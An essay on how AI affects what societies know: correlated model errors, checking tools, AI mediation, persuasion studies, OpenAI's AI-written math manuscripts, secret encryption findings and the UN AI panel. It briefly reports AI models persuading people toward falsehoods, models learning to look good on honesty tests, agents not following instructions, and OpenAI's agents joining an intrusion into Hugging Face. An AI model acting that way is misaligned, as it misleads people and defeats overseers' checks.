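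An adviser that is right 99% of the time would be more accurate than the 101 judges, so on a single question they should probably follow it. But a society also needs to find out which 1% of the answers are wrong, and this is hard if everyone has stopped checking.

Consulting several AI models would help if they made different mistakes. If three independent advisers were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice tests covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the wrong answers would have matched one third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built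 them.

If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their forecasts is about as accurate as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a market of these copies did no better than a single copy. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in versions that are now old, for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

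Some of Spiro's correlation would exist even if the models had nothing in common, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about test questions, where models that all fail on the hard ones will agree more than chance predicts. Whatever the cause, the mistakes don't cancel out for a society that relies on these models. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since different training data can't do much about a question that is simply hard. People may be a better source of second opinions. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, but only 0.41 between those of people and AI.

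Correlated errors can also do harm when nobody is voting. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan: each employer may be right to choose the most accurate screening program, while employers as a whole would do better with less accurate but independent evaluators. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Many of those people may have been unsuitable, so the comparison may overstate the problem, but a good applicant whom all the models misjudge would also be turned down by every firm.

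It is less clear that AI has already made people's errors more alike. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no detectable shift towards the models' answers beyond a general movement towards the truth. The study had little chance of detecting a small effect, and Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters. Readers of ordinary news may be more exposed. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. Developers may train new models on those articles, which would pass on the earlier models' mistakes.

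### Tools for checking and keeping score

Some proposed tools would help people check an adviser instead of following it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) explains how several of them could work, including provenance tracing, which follows a claim back to where it came from. A reader might tap on a newspaper's statement that a model had passed independent safety tests. Software would separate the article into individual claims, follow each citation and the citations behind it, and show the chain back to the original data. It might reveal that ten articles all relied on one press release from the model's developer, in which case the reader should count them as one source, since they could all repeat the same error.

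Supporters of a more ambitious version, a "full epistemic stack", want to save this work in a shared format so that the next reader, or the reader's AI assistant, doesn't have to repeat it. The record would include observations and who made them, the evidence behind each claim, and the main counterarguments. Users would decide for themselves how much to trust each source. This seems a wise precaution. A trade union and a ministry could weigh the same record differently, so a bad trust score would not mislead everyone at once, although a study missing from the record still could.

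Reliability tracking would do something similar for speakers. Software would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compare them with primary sources or later events. It might show that an executive is reliable about costs but not about release dates. Vague statements are hard to score, so Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. Some public figures would sue over their scores. They could also protect their scores by saying only bland things or deleting statements that turned out wrong, so the software would have to track that too.

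AI forecasting would put probabilities on thousands of questions and score them against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In Spiro's test, the best of the three models scored 0.161 and the Metaculus community scored 0.084. The models had no access to search, and newer systems may do much better. But forecasters earn trust on questions that are resolved fairly soon. They can't build a track record on whether superintelligence will stay under control, because if control is lost once, there may be no later forecasts to score.

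Using AI to check widely read posts would cost little per reader. Forethought estimated that, at 2025 prices, a note on a short social media post would cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial if thousands of people see it. Having AI examine every sentence a person reads would cost much more, at least a dollar an hour and possibly hundreds by the same estimate. *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the quality of the underlying models, the main constraint two years earlier, had become much less of one. Developers still have to build the tools properly, and people have to use them.

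Some tools could be useful before most people adopt them. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* notes that reliability ratings bring many of their benefits only when the public widely trusts them, but that journalists could benefit from automated searches of public records even if few others used them. Lawyers and economists could use provenance tracing in the same way. A panel that has to judge AI could therefore benefit from such tools without waiting for everyone else. But a small group could also end up knowing far more than the people it is supposed to serve, and could use accurate forecasts to outmanoeuvre them.

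Some people in AI safety argue that greatly improving society's ability to reason and coordinate might deserve even higher priority than technical work on aligning AI. Hardly anyone wants the world to end, so if people cause a catastrophe, it will probably be because they misunderstood what was happening or failed to act together. A society that became good enough at reasoning and coordinating could keep dealing with new dangers as they appeared.

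This is appealing, but people had similar hopes for the internet. Better tools might also produce a few factions that are honest and well coordinated internally, each wrong about something important. And the argument gives too little weight to people who understand a risk and accept it because they expect to gain.

### The Habermas Machine

Groups also need help with disagreements that more facts won't settle. In the best-known experiment, Tessler and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The researchers, based mainly at Google DeepMind, ran trials with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They recruited most of them online, although one part of the study used a sample chosen to mirror the population.

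Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

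Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56%, a narrow margin, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. Group members were less divided after the AI's mediation, but simply reading each other's opinions did not have this effect.

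*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later review by some of the same researchers, reports that statements revised after criticism won more approval, even allowing for the extra time people had put in. The first statements weighted the majority and minority roughly in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave the minority too much weight. The researchers think the main promise of AI mediation is speed, fairness and scale, not superhuman mediation. They note that little empirical work has examined how well AI does these jobs.

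Most of the time saved is the mediator's. According to *Habermolt* (2026), people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how many can take part. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That could bring in far more people, but if the representatives all ran on similar models, even a large assembly might contain few independent opinions.

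Other critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should steer people towards consensus. A statement that everybody can endorse may leave out what they disagree about. That would matter for a panel like Amir, Beth and Carlos's, which has to decide whether to release a model and can't just agree on wording.

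The experiment also gives little evidence about whether the groups came to know more. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If the participants all believed a false claim about a model's safety, the machine could help them agree on a well-written statement containing that claim. The machine seems better suited to helping people form a judgement than to establishing the facts behind it.

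### Persuasion works in both directions

An AI system that can bring a group's views closer together can presumably also shift them in another direction. Marchal and colleagues list political beliefs among the things language models are starting to change, and several experiments support this.

In the most hopeful of them, from 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans each discuss with GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it using specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs, so these conversations looked like a way to make many people better informed.

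The same persuasive ability also works for falsehoods. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz while either an AI or a paid human tried to talk them into particular answers. The AI persuaded more people than the humans did, whether it was arguing for correct answers or wrong ones.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study in the same year, with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them well made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded mainly by filling their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. Someone in conversation with a model has little chance of checking them all. Provenance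 tracing might help, if it were quick enough, because factual claims give the software something to check.

In 2026, Costello and colleagues ran another study of conspiracy theories, with 2,724 people who were unsure about one. GPT-4o was about as good at increasing their belief as at reducing it, and the safeguards in the standard version did little to prevent this. A later conversation could reverse the increase. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. So truth can have an advantage in these conversations, but only if whoever runs the model requires it to be accurate.

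Outsiders would need a way to check that a company had done so. Forethought suggests public tests of a model's honesty, including some in which testers change only the company's name in a question and see whether the model favors its own maker. Such tests could catch crude bias. Since models can learn to look good on tests, Forethought also recommends changing the methods from time to time.

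## What counts as known to humanity when machines make discoveries

To say whether AI makes a society better informed, one first has to decide when a society counts as knowing something. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method that people now call RSA. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977 and published it, but GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret for another twenty years. Whether humanity knew the method in 1975 depends on which of four things "known" means:

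- the result exists somewhere;
- someone has checked it;
- some people understand it;
- those who need it know that they can rely on it.

In 1975 a handful of people at GCHQ understood the method now called RSA, and Cocks's colleagues had checked it, but no bank could have known to use it. By 2000 millions of online shoppers had good reason to rely on RSA, though they had no idea how it worked.

People used to make every discovery, so someone understood at least part of each one. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, point out that a mathematics paper has traditionally been evidence that its author understood the result. An AI system can now produce a paper that nobody has understood, or even read.

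A body that tracks the knowledge frontier, the boundary between what people have established and what they have not, has to say what it counts as known. A government worried about codebreakers should care whether a method of attack exists, even if nobody has published it, while an engineer who needs a formula for a bridge should care whether anyone has checked it. If the body counted every result that exists, a company could push the frontier outwards just by publishing more.

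### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems or groups of related problems. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts a day later, because a sign error undid an argument in one of them that the other two depended on, and that it also revised 14 others. If a result only has to exist to count as known, hundreds of results became known when OpenAI published them, and a few stopped being known the next day.

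Far fewer of the results count as known if someone has to have checked them. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume that the computer had checked the main result.

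Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This seems a fair request, since a list of failures would help show the current limits of AI in mathematics.

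Human understanding of the results has advanced most slowly. The model used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result on average, but a mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years to get through them all. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field, found seven of them relevant, and told New Scientist that only one had a formal verification. Another mathematician could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

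People who might want to use the results have had to work out for themselves which ones are safe to rely on. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had released verified work before on a smaller scale, when the model wrote a Lean certificate for every argument in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* noted that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI estimated the computing power but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

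### What a proof checker leaves to people

A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the computer checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, explains that people can trust the result because only a small core of the program, the kernel, does the checking, and because users can export a proof and run it through other checkers. The other checkers matter because Lean has had at least one bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Even so, this process is much stricter than human refereeing. Lean would have rejected a proof with a sign error like the one in OpenAI's three manuscripts.

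People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If the writer accidentally required n to be both above and below 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a proof that did not establish Fermat's theorem.

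An expert can spot a mistake in two lines of code, but some formal statements depend on thousands. The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence that no faulty definition makes the theorem false, but weaker evidence that none makes it too easy to prove.

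Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then let him use a machine with 96 processor cores, so he was checking the company's work on equipment it provided. That is probably harmless for a theorem that nobody doubts, but it would be a poor arrangement if the company had a financial reason to want the result accepted.

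Several Lean specialists want much more of mathematics formalised, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that haste could cause lasting damage. The field had hoped to eliminate errors, but a careless definition in a shared library could lead everyone who builds on it into the same one.

### Secret weaknesses in encryption

Anyone can download OpenAI's manuscripts, but researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have also made discoveries that the public cannot see. While testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and reported them to the US government.

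The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research, except in small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the request came before rumours of a breakthrough spread in late November 2026. According to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, which relays a report by Axios, the NSA also asked Google, and it was unclear which companies had complied.

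On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that the NSA and two other US bodies said the AI and quantum advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The three bodies did not identify the methods at risk.

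OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

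It didn't help that Anthropic had published different results on encryption two days before the NSA's warning. Its four papers described a new attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers worked out that the attack would need more computation than existing ones, so it posed no practical danger. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, concludes from this that even a formally verified proof does not settle what the result means for security. But the cryptographers had seen only the papers, and a casual reader of the news could hardly have known that their reassurance did not cover the secret weaknesses.

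The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called the secret discovery behind the NSA's request new and valid, so somebody has presumably checked it, and some researchers understand it. A hospital in Nairobi knows only that it should replace its encryption, not whether its present system is among the weak ones. People who follow the subject closely have some clues. For example, thezvi notes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used method.

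Two companies and one government seem to have decided what everyone else could know. OpenAI and Anthropic say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. The hospital in Nairobi had no part in the decision, and as far as anyone has said, neither did the Kenyan government.

Keeping the methods secret was still probably right. In July Anthropic had openly disclosed a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The disclosure did little harm because HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard. Publishing an attack on encryption that banks already use would help thieves long before every bank could replace that encryption.

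The NSA is a less comfortable choice as the adviser on disclosure, because an agency that breaks codes can gain from weaknesses that stay open. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a random number generator in an official US standard, and the standards agency later dropped the generator. Nothing suggests that the NSA did anything similar this time. It told people to upgrade, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting a secret way to read their messages. But outsiders have to infer this from its behaviour, and this is harder because the companies haven't disclosed dates that would show how long the government knew before it warned the public.

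The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, accepts that disclosure needs care but objects to slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, so fewer attempts by honest researchers would leave more weaknesses for others to find first.

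History mostly supports Goldwasser's view. The inventors of RSA needed only four years to catch up with GCHQ. In the 1970s researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking codes and kept it secret at the NSA's request, and two Israeli academics published it around 1990. AI will probably shorten such gaps, but a short pause could still be useful if the gap is longer than the time defenders need. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027. A six-month pause might protect a lot of people if their rivals are a year behind, but it would mostly delay the discovery of other weaknesses if they are a month behind. The public has no good way to tell how far behind the rivals are.

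### Whether anyone needs to understand

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof came with some 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Hadari and Koberda ask what mathematicians had acquired. Mathematicians could show the public why it should accept the theorem, but explaining why the argument works, and which of its ideas could help with other problems, was a separate task.

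For many purposes the certificate is enough. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out how accurately a standard formula would estimate the number of primes below a given size if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Anyone can now use his error bound without reading the proof. Medicine has long worked like this. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

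Reliable checking also removes a limit on human science. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result, so people rely on reputations and on referees who may be tired. The proof checker Lean lets strangers build on each other's work. Lean can also aid human understanding. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using it to improve his own research, and AI has made this practical for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

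One argument for maintaining human understanding is that proof checkers can't tell whether a definition is wrong or whether an alarming theorem threatens a real encryption system. Only a person who understands the subject can judge either without relying on another machine. Another argument is that understanding is slow to rebuild. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages by about 100 authors. As specialists neared retirement, some of them set out to write a complete and simpler version while people who knew the argument were still around. The first volume came out in 1994, and new ones were still being published nearly thirty years later.

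Hadari and Koberda add another reason, which they call intergenerational epistemic stewardship. They argue that people should sustain human mathematical traditions, and chances to take part in them, whether or not mathematical progress still needs people. A generation that let the skill lapse would be making that choice for later generations, who might want it back and have nobody to learn it from.

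People may also stop noticing what they don't understand. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, warn that fluent AI answers give "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Their broader claim, that language models only continue patterns in text and have no model of the world, looks much less plausible after a year in which such models settled famous open problems. But the warning is about readers, and it may apply more strongly to a system that is nearly always right.

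People already depend on experts for most of what they know. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that experts do too, and pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. An airline passenger can rely on a machine-checked proof at least as well as on an engineer's word, and the proof is better at showing that the steps follow logically. But the passenger now usually relies, in the end, on people who understand the wing. An inquiry can question them after a crash, and other engineers can say that they are wrong. If an AI designed the wing and a program checked it, there might be nobody who could tell an inquiry whether the program had checked for the right storm conditions.

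So people who use a result rarely need to understand it, but a society needs some people who do, at least for the results it relies on most. They should not all work for the company that produced the result. This is a far more modest goal than having people understand all 722 manuscripts, and AI could help by explaining its own proofs.

### What to record for each result

A tracker could keep the four states apart by giving each result a short public entry. The entries might have looked like this in early December 2026:

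| Result | Status | Who has checked it | Who understands it | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Lean, with confirmation of the statement by its maintainers | Mathematicians are still drawing out the main ideas | Everyone |
| Lech's multiplicity conjecture | Proof published | Lean, but only for a corollary | No names on record | Everyone |
| OpenAI's three faulty manuscripts | Withdrawn | Accounts differ | Not applicable | Everyone |
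| Secret weaknesses in encryption | Found, details withheld | British officials call one discovery valid | Unnamed researchers | OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government, perhaps others |

Even the withdrawn manuscripts are not simple to enter in the tracker. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the mistake, but Infobae later reported that outside experts found it. This matters because a company that catches its own errors deserves more trust than one that waits for others to find them. The tracker should also record which results depend on which, so that one sign error flags every paper that uses the faulty step.

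Understanding is the hardest column to fill in. A signature would prove little, so the tracker could instead list people outside the company who have explained the proof to other specialists and answered their questions. An empty cell would then be informative, especially for a result that many others rely on.

Entries would need dates, and old versions should stay visible, as OpenAI has promised for its manuscripts. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* cites the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a model. On 18 February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at 2.8%, and a week later at 0.001%. Because the agency had published each estimate with its date, people could see that astronomers had learned more about the asteroid's path. The article proposes similar short updates for AI discoveries, which would separate what is known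 from what is confidential and include any action people need to take.

A tracker could also include secret results by registering their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Anyone who has the text can confirm that it matches the code, but recovering the text from the code is practically impossible if the text is long and unpredictable. A laboratory could register the hash of its full report on the day of a discovery and release the report years later, and everyone could then see how long it had been withheld. A short text, such as a title, can be guessed. thezvi recounts that the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper on 29 November, and someone had recovered the title by the next morning. Adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. Hashing cannot make a laboratory register a discovery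 that it would rather keep secret, so a tracker would also need people with the right to inspect laboratories.

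## Panels that report what is known

Even with a public record of individual discoveries, someone would have to weigh them together. A health minister deciding whether hospitals should use AI for diagnosis, or a diplomat preparing for talks on superintelligence, can't read thousands of entries. An assessment body is a panel that weighs the evidence and reports the state of knowledge to decision-makers, without deciding for them. People who propose one for AI usually have in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Its authors read what other scientists have published and report how strong the evidence is, but the IPCC does no research of its own.

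### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's 195 member states decide whether it will write a report. After a meeting of experts drafts an outline, the states settle the scope, schedule and budget. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations then nominate possible authors. An elected bureau chooses from these lists and can add experts it knows from their publications. Each team should cover the range of scientific views, include both newcomers and experienced authors, and have at least one author from a developing country, normally two or more.

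IPCC authors write a first draft, which outside experts usually have eight weeks to review. Any interested expert may send comments (IPCC factsheet, 2024). The authors then revise the chapters and draft a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments and experts review both for at least another eight weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who had no part in writing it and check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Its 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments.

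IPCC authors have to state how sure they are in fixed terms. They judge the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement between studies (low, medium or high), and combine the two into a confidence level from very low to very high. If they can estimate a probability, they use words with set meanings: "likely" is at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. This lets readers follow how knowledge changes. In 2001 the IPCC considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It moved to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause. By 2021 it called the human contribution to warming unequivocal.

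Last, scientists and government delegates meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and every government present has to agree. Governments accept the full report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without discussing each line, according to another IPCC factsheet (2024).

### What line-by-line approval gains and costs

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards, and negotiators who distrust each other can start from the same text. The scientists have some protection because the summary has to be consistent with the full report, and they are in the room to object to any change that would make it inconsistent.

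Approving IPCC summaries is slow and exhausting. An author of the IPCC's report on climate change and land wrote in ECO Magazine that delegates had five days to agree on about 40 pages, plus a reserve day that they often need. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that sessions often run through the night towards the end. It also describes a study in which Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of the summaries with the final versions. They found that government review and approval usually lengthened the text, by 17% to 53%, but shortened it where governments failed to agree on something politically sensitive.

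Negotiations between governments sometimes weaken a report's content. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates objected to the finding that people had an "appreciable" influence on the climate, and the meeting settled on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from a summary. *Politics of Approval*, a chapter on these negotiations, adds that governments start shaping a report much earlier, when they agree its outline and nominate its authors.

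The charts removed in Berlin stayed in the public full report, but few ministers are likely to have looked for them there. Still, governments that distrust each other have kept accepting the IPCC's findings for more than thirty years, and that may be worth losing some charts and weakening some adjectives.

### The UN's panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles the IPCC but gives governments much less control over the text of its reports. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't join. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs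 are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Secretary-General Guterres ran an open call and recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the American delegate called the selection "nontransparent", and that Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations.

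The panel's job is to summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Military AI is outside its remit. The resolution gives it no power to inspect a company, demand data or stop a model's release. The panel may not be permanent, because the Assembly can reconsider its mandate in the session that opens in September 2027.

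Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries mostly got their way, and the panel had full discretion over the contents of its first report, which it published less than five months after its members took office. The IPCC could hardly have published so quickly, and under its consensus rule the United States, which had voted against the panel, could have blocked any sentence in the summary. But no government has agreed to the text of the panel's report, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself.

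### What the panel found

The main warning of the first report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published on 1 July, is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes have not.

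Few countries have much influence over AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI. It concludes that access to AI isn't enough, because a country that relies on foreign models may have little control over their safeguards or how well they suit local needs.

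The effects of AI on ordinary people depend heavily on how they use it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved their results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version that gave hints improved them by 127%. On a later test of what they had learned, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, but the hints largely prevented this. The effects also depend on the language people use. A machine translation for patients into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, described the intravenous antibiotics they had received as insecticides.

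Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, which could explain part of the difference.

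The panel says it doesn't know whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up across an economy, or how much AI increases the danger of a deliberately created pandemic. It counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel describes a deeper problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to act well, but clear evidence may arrive only after the best chance to act has passed. The dilemma is hardest for engineered pandemics. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, but researchers don't know by how much. Nobody wants to wait for an attack to settle the question. But if a government now restricted AI models that can help with biology and the danger turned out to be small, it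 would have slowed medical research for little benefit.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem with new technologies. They are easy to control early on, when their harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are obvious, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. AI adds the problem of speed. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles just once every seven months, it grows more than a thousandfold in six years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a report on a six-year schedule would describe systems that few people still used.

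A yearly report is better, though still slow. The panel's next one should come out in time for a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. At the rates the panel cites, AI systems would by then complete tasks roughly three to six times as long. OpenAI's agents joined the intrusion into Hugging Face in the month the first report appeared, and the company published its 722 mathematics manuscripts in October.

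Shorter publications could fill some of the gap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises briefs on fast-moving issues on its *Preliminary Report* page. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that the panel's working groups publish twice a year and whenever something urgent came up, with the first version marked as preliminary. This seems sensible because a mistake in a preliminary brief, though embarrassing, can be corrected in weeks.

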